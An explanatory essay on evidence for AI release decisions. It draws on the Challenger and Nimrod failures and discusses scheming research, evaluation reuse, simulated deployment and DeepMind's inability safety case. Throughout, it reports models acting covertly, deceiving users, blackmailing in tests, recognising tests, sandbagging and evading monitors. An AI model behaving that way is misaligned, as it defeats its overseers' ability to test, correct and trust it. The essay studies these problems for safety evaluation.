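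That figure is rough because it uses a temperature cut-off chosen after looking at the data. The stronger leak test could also have caused some of the pattern, since all four cold flights came after its introduction. But the difference remains among the 15 flights that had the stronger test in their field joints, where all four cold flights had damage and only 2 of the 11 warmer ones did.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed all 23 flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. If *p* is the probability of damage to a primary O-ring in a field joint and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, fitting the model to the flight data gives:

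ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

At 60°F, each of the six O-rings in the field joints has about a 14% chance of damage, so the expected number of damaged O-rings is about 0.8. At 31°F, Challenger's launch temperature, the chance is about 82% and the expected number is about five.

Damage causes a disaster only if hot gas also gets past the primary O-ring and then the secondary. Allowing for those steps, Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, and about 2% at 60°F. On these figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points. Launching at 31°F would then have been justified only if the delay would have done more than a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew.

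The estimates are very uncertain. They extrapolate to 22°F below the coldest earlier flight, and a 95% confidence interval for the effect of temperature implies that the odds of damage were anywhere from 2 to about 400 times as high at 31°F as at 60°F. Evidence about the secondary O-ring was even scarcer, since heat had reached one on only two flights. Dalal and his colleagues expressed their uncertainty as a probability distribution for catastrophic failure, with a mean of 16% and a median of 13% at 31°F. At 60°F, the mean was 2% and the median 0.4%. Even 2% is a 1 in 50 chance of killing the crew, so the reanalysis does not show that it was safe to keep flying in mild weather.

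Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers for failing to make a chart that would have shown the danger. Robison and colleagues (2002), who included Boisjoly, replied that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' case. Tufte's own chart used temperatures that the engineers did not have that night, and mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. It also combined different kinds of damage, although the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past an O-ring before it sealed. A better chart might have helped them, but they had already correctly advised the managers not to launch. They based that advice on how cold rubber behaves and on the condition of the joints after the 53°F flight.

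Part of this objection also applies to the statistical reanalysis, which counts erosion and escaping gas together. The objection does not excuse NASA and Thiokol for failing to study the flight history earlier. They had a year after the 53°F flight to collect the temperatures, and the Commission found that neither had done a careful analysis.

### Whether to fly while the research continued

In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the task force was still working on it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission that he had done so "because I was asked to". Closing the problem would have ended the review of the seals before each flight without stopping the research. On 23 January, five days before the accident, Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the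 entry a mistake and said it was why the seals did not come up as an open problem at Challenger's readiness review.

A result that justifies research into a fault also bears on whether people should keep using the faulty system during that research. Someone with the authority to stop its use has to decide explicitly whether to allow this, and reconsider when new evidence arrives. The same applies to an AI developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model already in use.

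NASA headquarters had a chance to do this at the August 1985 briefing. The Commission concluded that the history presented there was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. Managers who thought that too drastic could at least have set a temperature limit while the research went on. The shuttle flew five times between the briefing and Challenger's last launch, at joint temperatures of 76, 79, 75, 76 and 58°F. A 53°F limit would not have delayed any of those flights, but it would have kept Challenger grounded on the morning of 28 January. It would still have allowed the 58°F flight two weeks earlier, during which another field-joint O-ring eroded.

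## Anti-scheming training and the reuse of evaluations

A model that does better on an evaluation after retraining may no longer have the fault or, as in the opening example, may only have learned to pass the test. Researchers can learn from either outcome, but a release committee needs to know which one occurred.

### Training against covert action

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of scheming. They could not observe a model's aims directly, so they counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports covert actions in several frontier models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

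The researchers then trained o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to read a set of principles and reason about them before it acts. The first principle ruled out covert action and strategic deception. Another required the model to refuse a task and alert a person if it could not follow the rules. The researchers hoped that the models would learn to act on these principles in new situations, rather than learn which actions brought a penalty.

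To check this, they used 26 held-out evaluations, with more than 180 simulated situations, that different researchers had built with different methods and for different uses. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in each. OpenAI also ran an internal test of deception in conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The rate of deception in that test fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measure different things in different ways, but OpenAI says it does not fully understand why the second improvement was so much smaller.

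These results are strong evidence for further research. The method worked on two models and in situations the training had not covered, and the disappointing result on ordinary conversations was an obvious place to start.

The fall in the measured rate is much weaker evidence for release. Some serious failures remained, and training against scheming can either remove it or teach a model to hide it better, both of which would lower the measured rate. Suppose such a large fall had a 95% chance of occurring if the training removed scheming and an 80% chance if it taught concealment. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the result would raise the probability that the training removed scheming from 50% to only 54%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, far below the 5.2 needed for release in the earlier example.

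### Whether the models knew they were being tested

The researchers read the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and found that models sometimes reasoned about being tested. Covert action became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added some. Anti-scheming training also made the models more aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they think they are in a test. Ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the models' abilities also increased this awareness.

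If training changed only o3's ability to recognise tests, o3 would have to recognise about 97% of them afterwards to bring the rate down from 13% to 0.4%. This rough calculation assumes that o3 recognised none of the tests before training and always behaves well when it recognises one.

Later evidence does not rule this out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, to judge whether transcripts of its behaviour came from tests or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, the copies correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts. But recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing it unprompted and changing behaviour in response. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being tested for alignment in only 1.2% of samples from one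 group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another.

Deception fell in ordinary conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. This suggests that at least some of the improvement in o3 and o4-mini was real. A release committee would still not know how often the models act covertly in real work.

### Choosing among model versions

A developer can weaken a test without training on it, by using it to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose there are 20 versions, each of which fails 3% of the time, and each faces 100 independent tests. The chance that a given version passes all of them is:

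0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

The chance that at least one of the 20 versions does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰)²⁰ ≈ 62%

If the developer releases that version on its clean record, the rule of three will give an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate, even though it is no better than the 19 versions the developer rejected. Accounting for all 20 attempts would raise the bound to about 5.8%.

The results from the rejected versions would suggest that the clean version passed by luck. Across all 20 versions, the developer would see about 60 failures in 2,000 tests, an average of 3%. The committee can notice this only if the developer reports the results for every version it tried.

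The 62% figure depends on the versions passing or failing independently. Snapshots from the same training run resemble one another, which makes it less likely that at least one will pass by luck. But retraining a model on the tests it failed makes a later pass more likely, whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere.

Choosing a version by its test results helps when some versions are safer than others. If 10 of the 20 failed 3% of the time and the other 10 failed 0.3% of the time, about 7.4 of the safer versions and 0.5 of the others would have clean records on average. About 6% of the clean versions would be the less safe kind, compared with half of all the versions. The developer is right to prefer a clean version, but the result used to choose it cannot also be an independent check on it.

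### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4 throughout the later stages of its training in 2025. In the system card it published with the model, the company reported that none of these snapshots showed significant signs of systematic deception or of strategically hiding abilities (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, doubted that this process would have stopped the release of a misaligned model. If a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training and stops when the model passes enough of them, the released model is certain to pass most of them. A deceptive model that recognised the tests could pass, and so could a model that had learned to behave well only in the situations they covered. Apollo had tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it, but did not test the version that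 Anthropic released. Nostalgebraist wanted the developer to run some tests only on the final version.

Anthropic researchers who had worked on the assessment replied that this did not describe their work. They said they had mainly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave, rather than relying on a fixed set of tests. They had not trained the model specifically against some of the faults they found, including a willingness to blackmail people in test scenarios, because a narrow fix might have hidden a problem they did not understand. They also argued that testing many snapshots was useful because a deceptive model would probably have shown signs of deception at some stage of its development.

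The researchers accepted part of the criticism. They had not deliberately set any test aside until the end, although they gave less weight to tests whose results had strongly influenced training. One of them acknowledged that searching for faults until nobody can find any more has much the same weakness as repeating a fixed test. The researchers also stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, and that their confidence in the release depended more on the model's limited capabilities.

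A developer that finds a dangerous fault has to try to fix it, even if the test that found it is then no longer independent. This includes faults found by held-out tests. As nostalgebraist conceded, a developer whose model fails the final test will presumably repair the model, which makes that test part of development.

### Keeping some evidence independent

The simplest remedy is to run new tests on the chosen version. In the example above, a version that passed the first 100 tests by luck but really fails 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 100 new ones.

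Using new tests for each version does not solve the problem if the developer can keep trying. Suppose it runs each of the 20 versions on a new set of 100 tests and releases the first that passes. The chance that a bad version gets through is again 62%. The developer therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require each version to pass more tests. With 20 attempts, requiring each version to pass about 200 tests without a failure would keep the overall chance of releasing a bad version to 5%. For a similar reason, drug regulators want to see a company's failed trials as well as its successful ones.

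Another approach limits what each use of a test reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, began by demonstrating the problem on data that contained no pattern. They gave each example 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no program could predict more than 50% of the labels except by luck. They then built a program from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data. The program appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out data because they had also used that data to choose the attributes.

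Their solution puts an algorithm between the researcher and the held-out data:

1. The researcher submits a result from the training data.
2. The algorithm compares it with the result on the held-out data.
3. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms the match and reveals nothing more.
4. If they differ too much, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, it stops answering.

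In the experiment, this prevented the false result, and in a second experiment it still let the researcher find real patterns. The method protects against learning too much about a particular dataset, but it assumes that the held-out data resemble the cases that matter. It also does not protect against a model that recognises a test.

An outside evaluator could apply the same idea by keeping its test questions secret and telling the developer only whether the model passed. This would hinder research, because researchers need to read the failures to understand them. A developer can therefore use an open set of tests to improve the model and a closed set to decide whether to release it.

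Outsiders already run some tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes alignment tests on three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In the institute's simulations, each model worked as a research assistant at an AI company. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also supports independent evaluation as extra evidence for claims about abilities and safeguards. Outside tests are most useful for clearance when evaluators examine the version that the developer will release.

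### How different a held-out test should be

Research in 2026 has examined what to hold out. Much of it concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts test questions into 15 subjects and excludes those that match the training from its main results. For a model trained on insecure code, it excludes requests for malware, because harmful answers would show only that the model had learned its task. It reports results on the excluded questions separately to check that the training worked.

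*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on apparently good examples can make a model worse in the subject they cover, which a developer could miss by testing only unrelated subjects. After training on privacy, the small model Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions, compared with 13% after training on safety. General alignment tests showed no considerable increase in misalignment. A release test therefore needs new questions on the subjects the developer trained on, as well as questions on other subjects.

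Improvements can also fade as tests become less like the training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model extra training on documents about well-behaved AI, partway through its development. It then behaved better than a model without this training on tests close to the training material, but not on tests where it carried out tasks as an agent. The anti-scheming study found wider improvement, but the gain was smaller in ordinary conversations, which shows why a release committee should want tests that resemble the intended use.

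The graders need to be independent too. Many evaluations use one AI model to judge another, and a model can learn to satisfy a particular judge's quirks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) guards against this by using two judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B. It trains models on one judge's scores and evaluates them with the other, on 72 tasks not used in training.

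The choice of questions can distort a result as much as the choice of model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the original study of emergent misalignment found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they chose in advance. The eight questions were good for showing that the problem exists and deserves study, but they would have exaggerated how often a user would encounter it.

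### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has tried to make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take users' conversations with an earlier model, from which identifying information has been automatically removed, and replace the earlier model's last answer with one written by the new model. An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders measure the rates of familiar kinds. The researchers use these rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can check the forecasts by later applying the same graders to real conversations with it.

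OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are dozens of times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next.

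Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were excellent and others were poor. All rates in the table are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
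| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. If a release committee had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have been well below it, but the released model would have exceeded it more than threefold. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT system, and estimate that a perfect copy would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

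The simulation method did best when behaviour changed. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12, while OpenAI's older approach, which relies on difficult prompts that previously caused misbehaviour, did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, guessing that each rate would be the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, which was better in only 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers also improved the simulation and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the outcomes.

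When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated ones to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. It reasoned about how people might be overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with between 62% and 76% of samples from the alignment tests. On each of the three measures of awareness, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. A low rate of misbehaviour in simulation is therefore less likely to come from a model behaving well because it suspects a test.

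Developers can use the same data for both research and release decisions. In a retrospective check, the audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Users also produce new conversations every day, so a developer that has trained a model on one batch can test it on another.

Outsiders cannot access those conversations, but the researchers also made rougher forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data.

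Simulation is least useful for rare and severe failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Replaying old conversations also cannot show what a model would do with an ability or tool that its predecessor lacked. A model that schemes only when it has a rare opportunity to do serious harm could pass, so the developer still needs to test for such scheming directly or show that the model could not carry it out.

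## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if its aims were harmful, because it lacked the abilities it would need to act on them. Safety researchers call this an argument from inability. Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that the model had good aims, which would be much harder.

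### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim about a system in a particular use. Its writers divide that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they state the assumptions the argument depends on. They also have to explain why the smaller claims together establish the top one.

Suppose a developer claims that a customer-service model will give at most 1 harmful answer per 1,000 prompts over the next six months. It might divide this into three sub-claims:

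- The failure rate in testing was low enough. The evidence is 3,000 test prompts without a harmful answer.
- The test prompts resemble what customers will send. The evidence is a comparison with past requests.
- The model will not change without a new test. The evidence is the company's procedure for updates.

The argument might assume that only customers can use the model. If the developer later opens it to the public, the second sub-claim may become false, and the clean test record will no longer support the top claim. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of the argument.

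Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms, and UK law has required them since 1992. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company explains how it will meet that goal. This lets regulators deal with new designs that no detailed rules cover, but they rely on the company's own argument about its product.

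### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the previous few years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, examined that document in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had presented its work as complete while leaving about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The fire hazard around the duct was one of them, and the Ministry's project team later classified it as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

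He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as a form to fill in. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake about the shuttle, but the Nimrod document added another danger, because people could assume from its existence that somebody had checked the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues call such exercises "paper safety".

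### The argument about Gemini

Phuong and colleagues based their case on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about one's own deployment. In outline, the argument is:

- **Top claim:** the model, as deployed, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
  - **To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both abilities.**
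    - It would need as much stealth as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm and the model would receive at least as much oversight.
    - It would need basic situational awareness, according to expert consensus.
  - **The model lacks at least one of them.**
    - It does worse than humans on tests that reflect the stealth needed for real scheming.
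    - It fails tests that a model with basic situational awareness would pass.

If both main sub-claims are true, the conclusion follows. Phuong and colleagues focused mainly on the risk of a model secretly sabotaging code, research or decisions inside the company that developed it.

Google DeepMind researchers wrote five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, a model had to pursue a forbidden goal without alerting an overseer, and the researchers compared its score with people's scores on the same task. Most of the awareness tests gave the model a task that it could finish only by noticing and removing a restriction on itself.

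Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 awareness challenges. It succeeded about 45% and 35% of the time on the two stealth challenges it solved, similar to human performance, and did poorly on the rest. It failed all 50 attempts on eight of the awareness challenges, and its best success rate on the other three was 46%.

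### From failed tests to inability

DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached either of the relevant capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". That conclusion goes beyond the scores because, by the rule of three, a model that fails 50 attempts could still succeed up to about 6% of the time at exactly the same task. A model working inside a company might have thousands of opportunities, although each failed attempt could expose it.

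The argument holds if the model lacks either ability, so it is more robust when errors in the two sets of tests are independent. Suppose that, despite the test results, there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. With independent errors, the chance that it has both is 1%. But if one flaw, such as deliberate underperformance, could spoil both sets of tests, the chance could be as high as 10%. If either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, the chance that the model had at least one would be 19%, even with independent errors.

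DeepMind also used the results to clear a later version. It sets alert thresholds well below its critical levels and assumes that if one model stays under an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. The stealth and awareness scores came from the March 2025 version. DeepMind did not report new scores for the May version, which it judged unlikely to have reached the critical level.

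### The external review

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published their review of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI evaluation and AI governance, and each worked about one day a week for three months. They relied mainly on public documents. DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

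The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. Each read the case alone before the team discussed it, so that the first opinions would not influence the others. They then checked every step, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, and wrote three counter-cases explaining why the evidence did not justify the conclusion. People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so the reviewers tried to balance this by showing that the model was unsafe to deploy.

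The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument along with its tests and many of its own doubts. But they found little evidence that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. They also cited a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

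Both incidents show that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that causes enormous damage. A model could disguise sabotage as that kind of mistake, and might need much less stealth than someone who has to conceal a long campaign. But both incidents were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could succeed without much stealth.

The tests also overlapped. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If a model without basic awareness were 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as a model with it, eleven independent failures would favour inability by about 86 to 1, but three would favour it by only 3.4 to 1. The reviewers avoided such figures because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective.

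Another problem was that DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. In use, a model also has tools, stored memory and instructions, which can give it facts it could not have worked out alone. The reviewers' diagram of a typical deployment had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered one. Overall, the reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the abilities the tests measured, and only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

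### Support for a release or research artefact

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research. They came up with 14 possible purposes, including supporting a deployment decision, encouraging outside feedback and heading off regulation.

There is evidence for both readings. The model card cites the paper and lists the test results beside those for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and DeepMind's policy allows external deployment only after the company has judged such results acceptable. But Phuong and colleagues wrote about an unnamed "model X" in "deployment Y", and they addressed internal deployment, not public release. According to the model card, DeepMind also runs separate evaluations, with held-out prompts, specifically to inform release decisions.

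The company's later policy makes the second reading more plausible. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and only illustrative, and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. This version came out after Gemini 2.5, so it is not conclusive evidence of how DeepMind used the results at the time.

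The answer affects how fair the review is, because Barrett and colleagues applied the standard for a deployment decision, and several of their criticisms would be too harsh for a research paper. Researchers can leave the deployment undefined and publish imperfect tests for others to improve, but a release committee needs to know which system it is approving and what will happen if the argument is wrong.

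DeepMind later used results of this kind to judge a released model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats that the misalignment tests have no explicit risk acceptance criteria. It also reports that outside evaluators found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model had too little stealth and situational awareness. They may have been right, but they were using exploratory tests to discount the outside evaluators' warning.

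### What a release case would have to add

Barrett and colleagues give developers a long list of recommendations. The table compares the main ones with the 2025 case.

| Part | In the 2025 case | Needed to support release |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Unclear | A named decision and an organisation that takes responsibility for it |
| System | Mainly the model by itself | The exact version, with its tools, memory and monitors |
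| Use | "Internal deployment", without details | Who will use it, for what tasks and with what access |
| Harm | "Severe harm", undefined | A defined level of harm and a limit on its probability |
| Oversight | A comparison with human employees | Evidence that reviewers and monitors catch harmful actions |
| Tests | Poor results on substitute tasks | Evidence that the model did its best and that the tasks predict behaviour in use |
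| Remaining doubts | A list | An estimate of the risk from each and a reason for accepting it |
| Duration | About four months, set informally | Specific changes that would end its validity |

DeepMind could supply some of these additions quickly, including which version it released and whether "internal deployment" meant only its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. Others, such as how well a human reviewer detects sabotage by an AI model, need new research. The reviewers would also want trusted outsiders to run the tests and read examples of the model's behaviour.

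### Whether a test can set an upper limit

A more general objection to arguments from inability is that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model may fail only because the evaluators used a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early.

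By the time DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for hacking ability, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro was scoring well above the scores first reported for it. DeepMind attributed the increase to changes in training and to better agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

The objection is especially serious for scheming, because a model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model with enough situational awareness to recognise a test of that ability could hide the ability, so the test is least reliable for the models that are most important to catch. Barrett and colleagues found no measures against sandbagging in the 2025 case.

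One reply is that evaluators can train a model to do its best. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored those abilities without the password. But these models hid their abilities because researchers had trained them to, and a scheming model might resist further training. Evaluators also need to produce good demonstrations, which gets harder as models become more capable than they are.

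Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, where a plan to fail a complicated test would probably show. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output. These results make large-scale sandbagging less likely, although readable reasoning may leave out part of what influenced the answer.

Another reply is based on DeepMind's alert thresholds. If a harmful act requires several simpler abilities, and a model performs badly at all of them even with expert help, it is unlikely to manage the whole act. This argument works best when evaluators know which abilities are necessary. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that evaluations can assess some misuse risks if evaluators try hard enough. Skilled testers can try as hard as the people who might misuse a model, but tests for scheming also depend on the model's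 own effort, which it may choose to limit.

Together these replies can make a limit on a model's abilities quite probable, but not as certain as the words "could not cause severe harm" in DeepMind's top claim suggest. Phuong and colleagues were more careful in their abstract, where they called such a model "almost certainly incapable".

### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Supporters often cite the record of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but that record is a good reason to use them for AI only if AI developers also use the techniques behind it.

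In those industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly proposed writing one after training, to argue that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced hazards throughout its development, not merely because the test aircraft did not crash. They want an AI safety case to cover decisions such as removing dangerous material from the training data. This approach would also suit safety cases for training runs.

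Barrett and colleagues also criticise the reasoning in DeepMind's case. They found that it moves directly from evidence to claims without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Another published AI example has the same gap in its argument that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on the password study, argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But the engineering tradition they defend can produce empty documents, as it did for the Nimrod, so following its procedures is not enough.

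It is also unclear how much of safety engineering will transfer to frontier models. Feakins and colleagues admit that many of its quantitative methods may not work for systems this unpredictable. One of their examples of reducing a risk is the anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, after which the developer might accept the remaining risk. Safety engineering lets developers include in their argument the concern that such training only taught the model to hide its scheming, but it does not yet give them a way to resolve that concern.

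### Arguments from inability as models improve

Arguments from inability become weaker as models improve, and developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities involved. A useful assistant has to understand its situation and plan several steps ahead. Later Gemini models have had mixed results on DeepMind's tests:

| Model | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 2 of 11 solved | 2 of 5 solved |
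| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3 of 11 solved | 1 of 4 solved |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Almost 100% success on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) still placed the model below the alert threshold for misalignment, because the model performed inconsistently on the other awareness challenges. The safety case needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, so weak stealth could support it even if situational awareness became strong. But the safety case would then depend on the stealth tests alone, and a mistake in them could undermine it.

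Cybersecurity tests show how quickly that protection can disappear. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of DeepMind's 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. DeepMind had already prepared a second set of 13 challenges that were more realistic. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these from start to finish, so the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level. It is reasonable to replace a test that has become too easy, but each new test needs its own evidence that a model that fails it is safe.

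A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* cites a finding that Gemini 3.1 produced more scheming-related reasoning than 3.0 and 2.5, and asks whether this is because smarter models are better at spotting opportunities to scheme or because 3.1 is less well aligned. The first explanation would weaken the argument from inability, while the second would make it more important that the argument is right.

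Developers can also rely on other safeguards. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) made several claims, including that the model was weak at deception and had no consistent dangerous goals, but cautioned that Anthropic was not highly confident in how well it had drawn out the model's abilities. Google DeepMind monitors the reasoning and actions of Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026, and the monitor can stop the model. Such a monitor could work even if the model were able to scheme, though DeepMind would need evidence that the model could not evade it.

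### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a convincing safety case may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a very low estimate of risk can be less reliable than the argument behind it seems to imply. The total probability of a disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

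Suppose a sound argument implies a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

That is about 11 in a million, and about 10 of the 11 come from the chance of a flaw. Making the original estimate even lower would hardly help. The chance of a flaw matters much more:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk |
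|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million |

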